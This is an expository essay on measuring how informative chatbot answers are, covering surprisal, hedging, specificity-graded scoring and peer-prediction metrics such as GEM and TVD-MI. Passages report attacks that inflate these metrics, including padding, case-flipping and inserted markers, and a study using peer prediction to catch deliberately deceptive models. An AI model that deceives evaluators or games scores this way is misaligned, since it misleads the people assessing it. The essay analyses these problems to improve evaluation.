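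Suppose the driver assigns 90% probability to whichever bridge an answer names and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other seven. After the direct answer, the probability of bridge 5 rises from 1/8 to 0.9, a gain of log₂ 7.2, or 2.85 bits. After the wrong answer, it falls to 1/70, a loss of 3.13 bits. Entropy falls by 2.25 bits in both cases, so a score based only on the driver's confidence would be the same for both answers.

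| Answer | Surprisal of what it asserts | Gain for a reader who trusts answers 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 bits | 2.85 bits |
| Padded | 3 bits | 2.85 bits |
| Vague | 1 bit | 0.85 bits |
| Wrong padded | 3 bits | −3.13 bits |
| All eight bridges named | infinite | 0 bits |

The last row assumes that a driver who hears eight incompatible answers ignores them all.

The size of the loss depends on how much the driver trusts the chatbot. At 99% trust, the driver gains 2.99 bits from a right answer and loses 6.45 from a wrong one. At complete trust, the loss is infinite. A driver with 90% trust gains on average if the chatbot is right more than about 52% of the time, while one with 99% trust needs it to be right more than 68% of the time. A more credulous reader therefore loses more bits from the same error, which seems correct, but an evaluator has to assume some level of trust before scoring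 anything.

### Why claims can't be scored separately and summed

Adding up the surprisal of each claim can understate how much information an answer gives. Suppose exactly one of eight bridges is closed, each is equally likely to be the closed one, and an answer reports that bridges 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 are open. Scored separately, these claims carry 0.19 bits each, or 1.35 bits in all. But from all seven, a driver can infer that bridge 5 is closed, which is worth 3 bits, so the sum misses more than half of the information.

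The chain rule of information theory gives the right total by scoring each claim on the assumption that the reader has taken in the earlier ones:

inf(s₁ and s₂ and s₃) = inf(s₁) + inf(s₂ | s₁) + inf(s₃ | s₁ and s₂).

The first "open" claim leaves seven of eight possibilities, the second leaves six of seven, and so on until the last leaves one of two. The claims are therefore worth 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.32, 0.42, 0.58 and 1 bit, which before rounding add up to exactly 3 bits.

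Repetition causes the opposite error. An evaluator who scores ten copies of "Bridge 5 is closed" separately gives them 30 bits in total. Under the chain rule, the first copy provides 3 bits and the other nine add none.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel noticed that two sentences together can carry far more information than the sum of what each carries alone. In their example, an object belongs to one of 64 equally likely kinds. One sentence narrows it to 32 kinds and another narrows it to a different set of 32, so each carries 1 bit. The two sets have only one kind in common, so together the sentences identify the object's kind and carry 6 bits.

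Their other measure, cont, happens to work for the open bridges, since each claim excludes 1/8 of the possibilities and seven of them exclude 7/8. It fails for unrelated facts. If three independent statements each have an even chance of being true, the first adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, although a reader would surely call them equally informative. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have two different notions of an amount of information, and that no single measure fits all their intuitions about it. Summing cont over ten repetitions of a claim also counts it ten times, so switching to cont doesn't remove the need to account for earlier claims.

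Scoring with the chain rule loses some of the transparency that made claim counting attractive. "Bridge 8 is open" is worth 1 bit at the end of the list and 0.19 bits at the beginning, so nobody can check its score without reading the claims before it. Someone also has to estimate the probability of each claim given all the earlier ones, which is much harder than looking the claim up.

An evaluator can still score each claim separately. A claim's gain is log(p_after / p_before), where p_before and p_after are the probabilities the reader assigns to the true answer before and after reading the claim. These gains add up to the gain for the whole answer because the intermediate probabilities cancel. A false claim that misleads the reader has a negative gain, and a later correction has a positive one.

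### Retreating to a vaguer answer

A chatbot often has to choose between a specific answer that may be wrong and a vague one that is safe. Suppose a user asks which bridge is closed, and the chatbot is certain that it is one of bridges 5 to 8 and thinks bridge 5 is the most likely. A score that only checks for truth favors "one of bridges 5 to 8" over "bridge 5". *Guessing as Compression* points out that such a score would also rate "Some country will win the World Cup" as an excellent guess.

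Philosophers of science faced this problem in the 1960s, when they asked which hypotheses a scientist should accept. If truth were the only aim, the safest policy would be to accept nothing but tautologies. Carl Hempel proposed that accepting a hypothesis earns its content if it is true and loses the same amount if it is false. With content C and probability p, the expected value is

pC − (1 − p)C = C(2p − 1).

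The direct answer has a content of 7/8 and the vague one has a content of 1/2. The vague answer is certain to be true here, so the direct answer is better only if the chatbot is more than 79% confident in bridge 5.

Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), made the weight given to content adjustable. An answer's value is T + qC, where T is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, C is the answer's content, and q is a number up to 1 that expresses how much risk the inquirer will accept for the sake of content. The direct answer is now the better choice when p is above 1 − 3q/8, which is 62.5% for the boldest inquirer, with q at 1, and 81% with q at 0.5. Because q cannot exceed 1, no false answer outranks a true one, however much the false one asserts. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) treats truth and information as the basic cognitive values in Levi's theory of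 inquiry.

Nothing in the theory fixes q. Dorst (2022), in *Good Guesses*, finds the same trade-off in everyday guessing. When people guess where someone will study, "Yale or Harvard" can be a natural answer and "Yale, Stanford, or NYU" an odd one, even if the first has a 68% chance of being right and the second 70%. Some people will say just "Yale" and others will name three schools, and Dorst regards neither as a mistake. If that is right, the scores from a benchmark that sets one trade-off for everybody reflect how well answers suit one kind of reader, not how good they are for all readers.

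Psychologists have measured how much accuracy people will give up for informativeness. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had participants rank estimates that differed in precision. In one comparison, they told participants that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which was the better estimate, "140–150" or "50–300." About 90% preferred the first, although only the second contained the true number. The rankings fitted a model that, much like Levi's formula, adds separate terms for accuracy and informativeness.

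Accuracy in this model is a matter of degree. Yaniv and Foster divide the distance between the truth and the middle of the estimate by the estimate's width. For "140–150" that gives 14/10 = 1.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a caterer to show that a false statement can be more informative than a true one. If 200 guests are coming, the caterer would rather hear "201 guests" than "between 100 and 200".

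These results don't carry over to every question. A near miss is useful for quantities because 150 is close to 159 and most plans would work with either number. But if bridge 5 is closed, a driver who believes the closed one is bridge 4 could drive straight to bridge 5, even if the two are next to each other. Giving credit for near misses would require knowing which errors are small for the reader's purpose.

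People also lean toward precision when they answer questions themselves. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. One group had to give ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. The median participant's ranges would have needed to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

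The respondents did take some account of their uncertainty. In another group, who could choose how coarse their answers were, they were right about as often with coarse units as with fine ones, excluding the option that covered the whole range. This suggests that they chose coarser units when they knew less. Yaniv and Foster's explanation is that listeners can appreciate a precise estimate immediately but usually discover its errors later. The same problem could affect chatbot ratings based on first impressions.

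Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people with little knowledge of a topic often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even when they had full control over the precision. The option to answer "don't know" changed this behavior because it let them avoid choosing between an answer they didn't trust and one too vague to be worth giving. A score meant to discourage unsupported precision therefore has to assign a value to "I don't know".

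### Grading answers by their specificity

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, set that value at zero. Their study covers dates and places of birth and death for 1,640 prominent people. A model can answer such a question at several levels, for example with a day, a year or a century. The gain for a correct answer at level ℓ is

G(ℓ) = log(Ω₀ / Ω(ℓ)) / log(Ω₀ / Ω*),

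where Ω₀ is the range of possibilities before the answer, Ω(ℓ) is the range that remains after it, and Ω* is the range at the finest level. This is surprisal under the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely, rescaled so that the finest answer scores 1. For dates the initial range is 1,000 years, and for places it is 1,092 cities.

| Date | Gain | Place | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | Continent | 0.18 |
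| Decade | 0.36 | Country | 0.51 |
| Year | 0.54 | Region | 0.80 |
| Day | 1.00 | City | 1.00 |

The utility of an answer is G(ℓ) if it is correct, 0 if the model declines to answer, and −1 if it is wrong. Earlier scores of this kind gave both errors and refusals zero in evaluation, so guessing never scored worse than declining. With the penalty, answering has a higher expected utility than declining only when the model's confidence is above 1 / (1 + G(ℓ)). This threshold is 50% for an answer that names a day, 65% for a year and 85% for a century, because less informative answers earn less when correct. A model that is certain of the year should add the day only if it is more than 77% sure of it.

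Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question from a model and trained on the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared, rather than on this formula directly. If the samples gave different days in 1879, for instance, the training answer was the year. If they agreed on nothing, it was "I don't know." They then tested the tuned models on people left out of the training. The table gives average utility multiplied by 100. The fixed-level columns show the untuned model's results when every answer finer than a certain level, such as the year, is cut back to that level. Ellinger and Groh chose the level that worked best on the test questions, which makes this a demanding comparison.

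| Model | Dates, before → after | Dates, best fixed level | Places, before → after | Places, best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 → 3.5 | 3.4 | −34.1 → 9.5 | −7.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 → 29.6 | 15.0 | −12.0 → 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 → 37.5 | 29.3 | −19.3 → 12.5 | −7.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 → 15.5 | 29.9 | 19.2 → 16.5 | 19.2 |

Three of the four models beat the best fixed level on both kinds of question, although LFM's lead on dates is negligible, so these models did more than make every answer vaguer. Gemma, the largest, would have done better with its dates cut back to the year and its places unchanged.

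The results for LFM also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. Reducing its dates to the century raises accuracy from 14% to 87%, but the utility of those answers is only 3.4. The tuned model's answers have about the same utility because they are often more specific, although only 56% of them are right.

The measured effect of tuning depends heavily on the penalty for errors. If errors score 0 instead of −1, tuning lowers the score on places for all four models, and Ministral's falls from 43.9 to 11.1. On dates, tuning still raises the score for every model except Qwen. So for places the benefit comes entirely from avoiding errors, and whether Ministral improved depends on whether a wrong birthplace is much worse than none. Ellinger and Groh justify the penalty by saying that wrong answers can mislead people, which is reasonable, but their data don't show that −1 is the right value. They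 acknowledge that a fixed penalty overlooks differences in context.

The penalty is also the same for every error, so a birth date that is one day off is penalized as much as one in the wrong century. Yaniv and Foster's participants, however, clearly distinguished near misses from large errors. The formula cannot handle every vague answer either. Ellinger and Groh leave out conflicting alternatives such as "either A or B," even though these can convey useful partial information, and "one of bridges 5 to 8" is a similar answer.

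Ellinger and Groh also tried a cruder rule on questions without a fixed scale of dates or places. It ranks a correct answer above a refusal and a refusal above an error, and uses specificity only to break ties between correct answers. Under this rule, "an author" is a safe answer to a question about who wrote a book. Generic answers like this won more often than they lost against every model, tuned or not. To discourage vague answers, a score has to use specificity for more than breaking ties.

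A chatbot can express its doubts instead of choosing between a bold answer and a vague one. Suppose it accurately gives bridge 5 a probability of 70% and bridges 6, 7 and 8 a probability of 10% each. A driver who learns all these probabilities gains 1.64 bits on average. A driver who hears only "Bridge 5 is closed," and rightly gives it a 70% chance of being true, gains 1.28 bits, while one who hears the vague answer gains 1 bit. Ordinary hedges convey less than the full probabilities. Ellinger and Groh note that "Probably March 10, 1879" doesn't reveal whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year.

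### Where the probabilities come from

All these measures are hard to apply in practice because they depend on the reader's probabilities, which nobody knows. Ellinger and Groh's formula starts from a range of 1,000 years, but most people who ask when Einstein was born already know roughly when he lived. For a reader who knows the century, "the 19th century" scores 0 instead of 0.18, and the correct year scores 0.44 instead of 0.54. Assigning the driver eight equal chances is just as artificial, since a real driver may have heard a rumor about bridge 5.

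Many comparisons of informativeness don't depend on the exact probabilities. If one true answer implies another, it rules out every possibility the other does, so its surprisal is at least as high whatever the reader believed beforehand. For example, "Bridge 5 is closed" is never less informative than "The closed bridge is one of bridges 5 to 8." An exact repetition adds no information for any reader who took in the first copy. The probabilities matter when neither claim implies the other, as when an evaluator has to compare the date of a battle with the name of the general. Evaluators can then publish the probabilities they assumed, as Ellinger and Groh do, so that critics can substitute others and recalculate.

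These calculations also assume a reader who immediately draws every logical consequence of what they learn. Carnap and Bar-Hillel call this reader an "ideal" receiver, who also knows all of mathematics. For this receiver, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information. They grant that it may carry a good deal for some people in a psychological sense, which their theory doesn't measure. In the bridge example, a hurried driver who reads that seven bridges are open may not work out that bridge 5 is closed, and a final sentence saying so would then be informative.

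A language model might seem to solve the problem, since it assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that it reads. But the surprisal of a sentence reflects its wording as well as its meaning. If each wording expresses only one meaning,

−log₂ P(sentence) = −log₂ P(meaning) − log₂ P(wording | meaning).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1/8 to bridge 5 being the closed one, and a probability of 1/16 to the wording "Bridge 5 is closed" if it is. The sentence then has a surprisal of 7 bits, of which only 3 concern the bridge. A more ornate wording with a probability of 1/1,024 would raise the total to 13 bits but give the driver no more information. Training a chatbot to increase total surprisal would therefore teach it to write strangely.

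The wording term disappears if the evaluator adds up the probabilities of all the sentences that express the same answer before taking the logarithm. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define surprisal for a whole set of valid answers this way. The method works well when the possible answers form a short list, because the evaluator can compare the probability the model assigns to each of the eight bridges being closed before and after it reads the text. A filler claim such as "Bridge 5 opened in 1931" then scores zero, however surprising it is, if it doesn't change those probabilities. The method works less well for a request to explain the causes of a war, which has no short list of possible answers.

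Ellinger and Groh reduce the effect of wording by comparing answers. For part of their training data, they checked whether a model gave the correct answer a higher average probability per token than each of 20 wrong answers of the same type. The correct answer had to rank first under three phrasings of the question. This test helps establish whether a model recognizes an answer, but its result is a pass or fail rather than a number of bits.

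Even with the wording removed, the probabilities describe the model, not the person asking. A model trained on reports of the bridge closure will give the news a high probability, even if the person hasn't heard it. A model's growing confidence also doesn't show that an answer is correct. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four sets of reasoning problems and found that, in models with only basic training, a fall in uncertainty didn't reliably go with a higher probability for the right answer. Further training generally strengthened this connection, but the connection could weaken when the problems were too hard for the model. An evaluator who uses a model as a stand-in reader therefore also needs the correct answer, and for many open-ended questions nobody has written one down. Scores based on mutual information are meant to remove that need by measuring how much one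 answer helps to predict another answer to the same question.

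## Scoring an answer by what it shares with independent answers

Tasks such as reviewing a scientific paper have no answer key. But other people have usually reviewed the same paper, and an evaluator can compare the reviews without assuming that any of them is right. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the peer-prediction method, which does this by rewarding a reviewer whose report helps to predict the report of a peer, someone else who judged the same thing.

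If the reviewer reports x and the peer reports y, the reviewer's reward is log P(y | x), the log probability of the peer's report given the reviewer's. A reviewer who expects the peer to read the paper and report honestly does best by doing the same, because a careless or dishonest report predicts the peer's report less well.

To calculate the reward, the evaluator has to know how likely every possible report is given every other one. Past data can supply these probabilities for reports such as "good" and "bad," but not for whole paragraphs. Language models made the method practical for text because they can assign a probability to any passage.

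### What two answers about a bridge share

Suppose two chatbots independently answer the driver's question. Each names the closed bridge 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random. The evaluator doesn't know which bridge is closed, so it treats one chatbot's answer as a reference and gives the other chatbot a score of

log₂ P(reference | answer) − log₂ P(reference).

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, is positive when the answer makes the reference more likely. For the table, we assume that the vague answer is also right 90% of the time and that the evaluator knows all these probabilities.

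| Answer | Score if the reference names bridge 5 | Score if the reference names bridge 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.70 bits | −2.21 bits |
| Padded | 2.70 bits | −2.21 bits |
| Vague | 0.77 bits | −1.78 bits |
| Wrong padded | −2.21 bits | 2.70 bits |

When the reference is wrong, an answer that repeats its mistake gets the top score. Over many days, however, the two chatbots name the same bridge 81% of the time, and the average score is 1.77 bits. This average is the mutual information between the two answers, or how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

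I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

Either answer alone gives 2.25 bits of information about the bridge. The two answers share less than that with each other because either chatbot can be wrong where the other is right.

The main attraction of this score is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let X′ be a reworked version of answer X, made without any further access to the task or the reference Y. Then

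I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

The information that X and X′ together give about Y equals both I(X; Y) + I(X′; Y | X) and I(X′; Y) + I(X; Y | X′). The term I(X′; Y | X) is zero because the reworked version adds no information about the reference once the original is known. Since I(X; Y | X′) can't be negative, I(X′; Y) can't exceed I(X; Y).

A chatbot therefore can't raise its average score by rephrasing its answer, repeating it ten times or attaching the same nine sentences to every answer. This holds no matter how the other source behaves. A single reworked answer can still score higher by luck, since the inequality applies only to averages.

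### GPPM

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, turned peer prediction into a score for text, the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM). A language model first rewrites two reviews as lists of judgments in a standard format, so that a shared writing style doesn't raise the score. A second model, Llama 2, then receives one rewritten review, x, and an instruction to act as the other reviewer. The evaluator feeds it the other rewritten review, y, and records the probability it gives to each successive token. The score is log P(y | x), the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities.

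Some providers don't reveal their models' token probabilities. For those models, Lu and colleagues have GPT-4 rate how strongly one review supports or contradicts each judgment in the other, on a scale from −3 to 3, and add up the ratings.

A variant, GSPPM, also puts a synopsis of the paper, such as its abstract, into the prompt. A review that only restates the abstract then adds nothing to what the model can already predict.

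Lu and colleagues tested both versions on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They replaced a human review with one by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 and scored it against another human review of the same paper. In 500 trials, a GPT-3.5 review lowered the average score by 10.0 points under GPPM and 9.2 under GSPPM. A GPT-4 review lowered it by 2.9 points under GPPM and 5.4 under GSPPM.

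The changes varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation for GPT-4 of 20.5 points under GPPM and 14.7 under GSPPM. They roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that the human review would score higher only about 56% of the time under GPPM and 64% under GSPPM. That may be enough to reward reviewers fairly over a long period, but it's a poor basis for judging any one review. Lu and colleagues also assumed, without checking, that the human reviews were better. Since the references were human too, some of the difference could come from habits that human reviewers share.

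### GEM and GEM-S

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, adapted the method to compare language models. GPPM's score depends partly on how predictable the reference is, which makes scores for different papers hard to compare. Their Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, or GEM, subtracts this baseline:

GEM = log P(reference | answer) − log P(reference).

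GPT-4o first rewrites both texts as short lines that begin with phrases such as "The reviewer appreciates" or "The reviewer criticizes." Llama 3.1, in a version with 8 billion parameters, then calculates the probability of the rewritten reference with and without the rewritten answer in its prompt. GEM-S includes a synopsis in both prompts:

GEM-S = log P(reference | answer, synopsis) − log P(reference | synopsis).

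If the synopsis already makes a judgment likely, an answer that repeats the judgment gains little.

For the main test, Xu and colleagues took 300 ICLR papers from 2023 with three human reviews each. They altered one review and used the other two as references. For comparison, they had GPT-4o read the paper and grade the review from 0 to 10, a method they call the examiner. The table shows the change in average score, in standard deviations. A good method's score should fall in the first three rows and not rise in the last three.

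| Change to the review | GPT-4o examiner | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them, then have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

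The examiner's worst failure, shown in the third row, was to score reviews that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote from the abstract alone above reviews by people with access to the whole paper. GEM-S gives little credit for restating the abstract, and it penalized this substitution more than any other change. On a separate set of about 180 student reviews, the examiner's scores agreed slightly better with an instructor's grades, with a rank correlation of 0.54 against 0.48 for GEM-S.

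The last row is weaker evidence that the scores resist padding than it seems. The added sentences were mostly templates such as "This section provides an overview of the key contributions," and GPT-4o had instructions to list only the evaluations in a review, so most of the filler would have been removed before scoring. When Llama 3.2 rewrote the reviews instead, the same filler raised GEM by 0.14 and GEM-S by 0.11, about as much as it raised the examiner's grade. The protection against padding in this test came at least as much from a good rewriting model as from the inequality.

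The second row comes closer to testing realistic padding. GPT-4o saw only the remaining sentences and was told to add nothing significant. Unless it remembered the papers from its training, its additions can't have carried new information about the other reviews. Yet they reversed about a quarter of the drop in GEM that the deletions had caused, and half of the drop in GEM-S. This is probably because the inequality describes an ideal predictor, which would already have inferred whatever the remaining sentences imply. A small language model may predict better with those implications written out, so stating the obvious can still raise its estimate.

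Xu and colleagues do allow for such errors in their theory. They prove that a noisier version of a reviewer can't outscore the original by more than ε in the long run, where ε limits how far the model's probabilities can differ from the true ones. They call this limit a strong assumption.

The rewriting step also removes much of what makes a review useful. GPT-4o is instructed to leave out the paper's topics, ideas, methods and findings, as well as any mathematical symbols. "The proof of Lemma 3 fails when n is odd" and "I didn't like the proof" would presumably both become "The reviewer criticizes the proof." GEM would then score them the same, even though an author could act on only the first.

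The predicting model can be much weaker than the models being evaluated. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used the same difference of log-probabilities to tell honest answers from deliberately deceptive ones. Language models that judged the answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the size of the predicting model, presumably because predicting one answer from another doesn't require knowing which is right.

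Qiu and colleagues' printed algorithm could reward padding because it pairs each answer with itself as well as with every other answer. An answer predicts its own text almost perfectly, so the self-pairing term is close to the text's total surprisal, which grows with every sentence. Leaving out the self-pairings would remove the problem.

### TVD-MI

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replaced the probabilities with a question that any chatbot can answer: do these two responses come from the same source? The evaluator asks this about real pairs, which respond to the same document, and shuffled pairs, which respond to different ones. The score is

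TVD-MI = true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1,

where the true-positive rate is the share of real pairs the model recognizes and the true-negative rate is the share of shuffled pairs it rejects. A model that recognizes 90% of the real pairs and rejects 95% of the shuffled ones gives a score of 0.85. If a response is so generic that the model accepts 60% of its pairs whether they are real or shuffled, the score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.

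The name refers to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here the distributions are of real and shuffled pairs, and the event is that the model accepts a pair. Since this is only one possible event, the score can't exceed the true distance, apart from sampling error. The distance itself obeys the data-processing inequality.

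Robertson and Koyejo chose total variation because it is easier to establish from limited data. They prove that, without assumptions about how people or models write, no method can reliably certify more than log M of ordinary mutual information from N sampled pairs, where M is 2kN² and k sets the accepted risk of error. Ten times as many pairs raise this limit by only 6.6 bits. The limit for total variation is 1 − 1/M, which is close to the maximum of 1 even for small samples. This supports the measure, but it doesn't show that asking a chatbot comes close to the limit.

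In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each response in ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. Some versions were faithful, some changed only the style, and others distorted the source or were low-effort. The experiments tested whether two faithful responses scored higher as a pair than a faithful response paired with a distorted or low-effort one. Results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random faithful pair outscores a random mixed pair, so 0.5 is chance.

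Without any attack, TVD-MI reached 0.70 to 0.77 on the nine translation and summary datasets but only 0.54 on peer reviews. Robertson and Koyejo then altered summaries of Reddit posts in four ways. For the automated judge, they used the same model as for TVD-MI but asked it which response was better.

| Attack on the summaries | TVD-MI | Judge that saw the source | Judge that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
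| Flip the case of every fifth character | 0.707 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Change the format and insert tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Append a fixed string of X's | 0.759 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Insert short markers at intervals | 0.714 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Before the attacks, TVD-MI scored 0.772 on this dataset, and the judge that saw the source scored 0.655. The attacks lowered TVD-MI's score by at most 0.065. They lowered the judge's by up to 0.119, but barely changed it in two of the four cases. The comparison also favors TVD-MI somewhat, because deciding which pairs of responses share information is close to the task already in its prompt, whereas the judge's preferences first had to be converted into win rates.

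None of these attacks adds a true statement, so they show little about whether the estimate rewards trivial truths. But they show that the estimate can rise when, by the inequality, the real quantity can't. Flipping the case of letters, for example, adds no information, but it raised the average TVD-MI score by 0.07. *PromptNCE* (2026), which studies how to get probabilities of this kind by prompting, likewise reports that standard contrastive methods inflate some estimates.

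The inserted markers raised the score most, by 0.11. Robertson and Koyejo derived these codes from the context, so summaries of the same post probably had matching codes. A matching code shows that two summaries have the same source but gives a reader no information.

The results for particular kinds of response also show that the score tracks quality only loosely. On news articles, summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy scored 0.623, almost as high as the human-written summaries at 0.636. The judge that had access to the source did far worse, giving the conspiracy summaries 0.703 and the human-written ones 0.234. On ICLR papers, low-effort reviews scored 0.894, close to the 0.901 for faithful reviews, evidently because even a low-effort review contains enough to identify the paper. The real human reviews scored 0.818.

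The wrong padded answer about the bridges could pass for the same reason. If the shuffled pairs come from different cities, an answer that names bridge 4 and one that names bridge 5 are still recognizably about the same city.

### Padding that the guarantee doesn't cover

The data-processing inequality applies when a chatbot only reworks what it has already written. If the chatbot adds a fact from its training or another detail from the source, it brings in new information, and its score can rise whether or not the reader needed the addition.

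Suppose the test covers many cities, the evaluator doesn't see the question, and the reference reads "The city has eight bridges. Bridge 5 is closed." If 16 different bridge counts are equally common among the cities, an answer that gives the right count makes that part of the reference 16 times as likely, which scores 4 bits. Naming the closed bridge scores only 3 bits, even though the driver already knew the count.

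Comparing an answer with references for other tasks only partly solves this, because the choice of tasks partly determines which truths count as trivial. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* that an unrelated reference discounts text common across tasks. "Cars cannot cross a closed bridge" fits every city and gets no credit, but "The city has eight bridges" helps to identify this one. If the other tasks all concerned the same city on different days, the bridge count would get no credit either, and only the closure would matter.

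A synopsis deals with the problem more directly. If it includes the number of bridges, repeating that number adds nothing to the GEM-S score. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, where language models review ICLR papers, several large models outscored the average human reviewer on GEM, and on GEM-S with the abstract as the synopsis. But when the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers came first.

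Claude 3 Opus, the best model, scored 25.8 on GEM, 11.5 with the abstract and 5.9 with the longer synopsis. Gemini Pro's score fell from 14.7 to 4.1 and then to −0.3, so its reviews no longer helped to predict the human ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models repeat what authors say about their own work, while human reviewers leave it out. If so, plain GEM penalizes people for leaving out the obvious. Someone has to decide what goes into the synopsis, which serves the same purpose as Core's list of assumed claims.

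Scores based on shared information cope well with the obscure facts that get past Core. When someone asks about closures, for example, "Bridge 5 opened in 1931" adds nothing to an answer's score if other sources don't mention it in their answers. Padding raises the score only if it matches what other answers contain, which rules out most random trivia but not the standard background that every answer on a topic tends to include.

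Robertson and Koyejo concede that resistance to manipulation doesn't guarantee quality, because a model can add "shared but unhelpful overlap." They describe but didn't test an attack in which a model packs its response with as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not. In a news summary, this could mean listing every name, date and place in the article. They recommend using TVD-MI alongside judgment from experts in the field, not as a ranking on its own.

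### When the other answers are incomplete or alike

If only one chatbot knows that bridge 5 will reopen at noon, it gets no credit for saying so, even though the driver would want to know. This is because the fact doesn't help to predict references that omit it. Using more references reduces the problem. If one informed source in ten would mention the reopening, at least one of two references will include it 19% of the time, and at least one of ten will include it 65% of the time. An insight that nobody else has had still gets no credit, however many references are used.

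The opposite problem arises when the sources resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task. The methods assume that the answer and the reference are independent once the task is fixed, but language models with similar training may share mistakes, favorite points and stock caveats. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tested this on four sets of labeling tasks. Labels from two language models still shared more information than random labels would, even after the calculation accounted for another sample from one of the models. Xu and colleagues warn that GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o first if every reference came from GPT-4o, so they require references that contain original human information.

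Sources can also settle on the same shortcut. Lu and colleagues cite a peer-grading result in which all the graders score well by relying on a signal that takes little effort to get, instead of reading the work. A grader who reads carefully then gains nothing, because the others' reports contain only that signal. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form the highest-scoring equilibrium when everyone shares the same background beliefs, and that a large and varied pool of participants can make up for some disagreement in those beliefs. Their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, but not a group that colludes.

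Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, removes the other sources altogether. The evaluator asks a chatbot a question and keeps the answer. It then repeats the question until an answer matches the original, which takes s attempts, and asks randomly chosen new questions until an answer matches, which takes n attempts. The payment is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(s − 1)),

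where a sum with no terms is zero. If each repeat matches with probability q and each new question with probability p, the payment averages log(q / p). Averaged over all questions and answers, this equals the information the answers carry about the task, without the loss that comes from a peer's mistakes. For a chatbot that names the right bridge 90% of the time, it comes to 2.25 bits instead of 1.77.

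Someone still has to decide which answers match. This is easy for bridge numbers but hard for essays, because two attempts almost never use the same words. If answers count as different whenever their background facts differ, a chatbot that reliably adds the city's bridge count can earn credit for it here too. The method also can't detect a consistent error, because it compares a chatbot only with itself. A chatbot that always named the bridge numbered one below the closed one (and bridge 8 when bridge 1 was closed) would earn the full 3 bits, even though every answer was false.

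## Scoring an answer by the questions it settles

A chatbot that is consistently wrong can get a full score for information even when it sends drivers to a closed bridge. People usually ask a question because they have something to decide or find out. If answers are scored by the questions they settle, an answer deserves credit only for each question it settles that the reader needed to settle.

With this method, trivial truths need no filter. A driver planning a route doesn't ask whether cars can cross a closed bridge, so mentioning it adds nothing to an answer's score. "Bridge 5 opened in 1931" also adds nothing, although it is surprising enough to get past Core. Repeating a sentence doesn't raise the score, because the first statement already settled the question. The evaluator also no longer needs K, since the list of questions determines how much a complete answer has to cover. The drawback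 is that somebody has to decide what the reader needs and write the list.

Some evaluators check an answer against a list of facts it should contain. Others show the answer to a reader, usually another language model, and test what that reader can work out from it.

### Nuggets and pyramids

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a yearly evaluation of search systems, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In 2003, TREC needed a way to score answers to open questions about a person or a thing. Its assessors read the relevant documents and listed nuggets, the pieces of information that a good answer should contain. They labeled a nugget vital if every good answer must include it and okay if it was welcome but not required. Then they noted which nuggets each answer contained.

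If an answer contains v of the V vital nuggets and o okay ones, its recall is R = v / V. Okay nuggets don't raise recall, but both kinds earn the answer a length allowance of 100 characters each, not counting spaces:

A = 100(v + o).

An answer of length L has a precision P of 1 if it stays within the allowance and A / L if it doesn't. The score combines the two:

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R).

TREC set β to 5 that year, which makes recall count for far more than precision.

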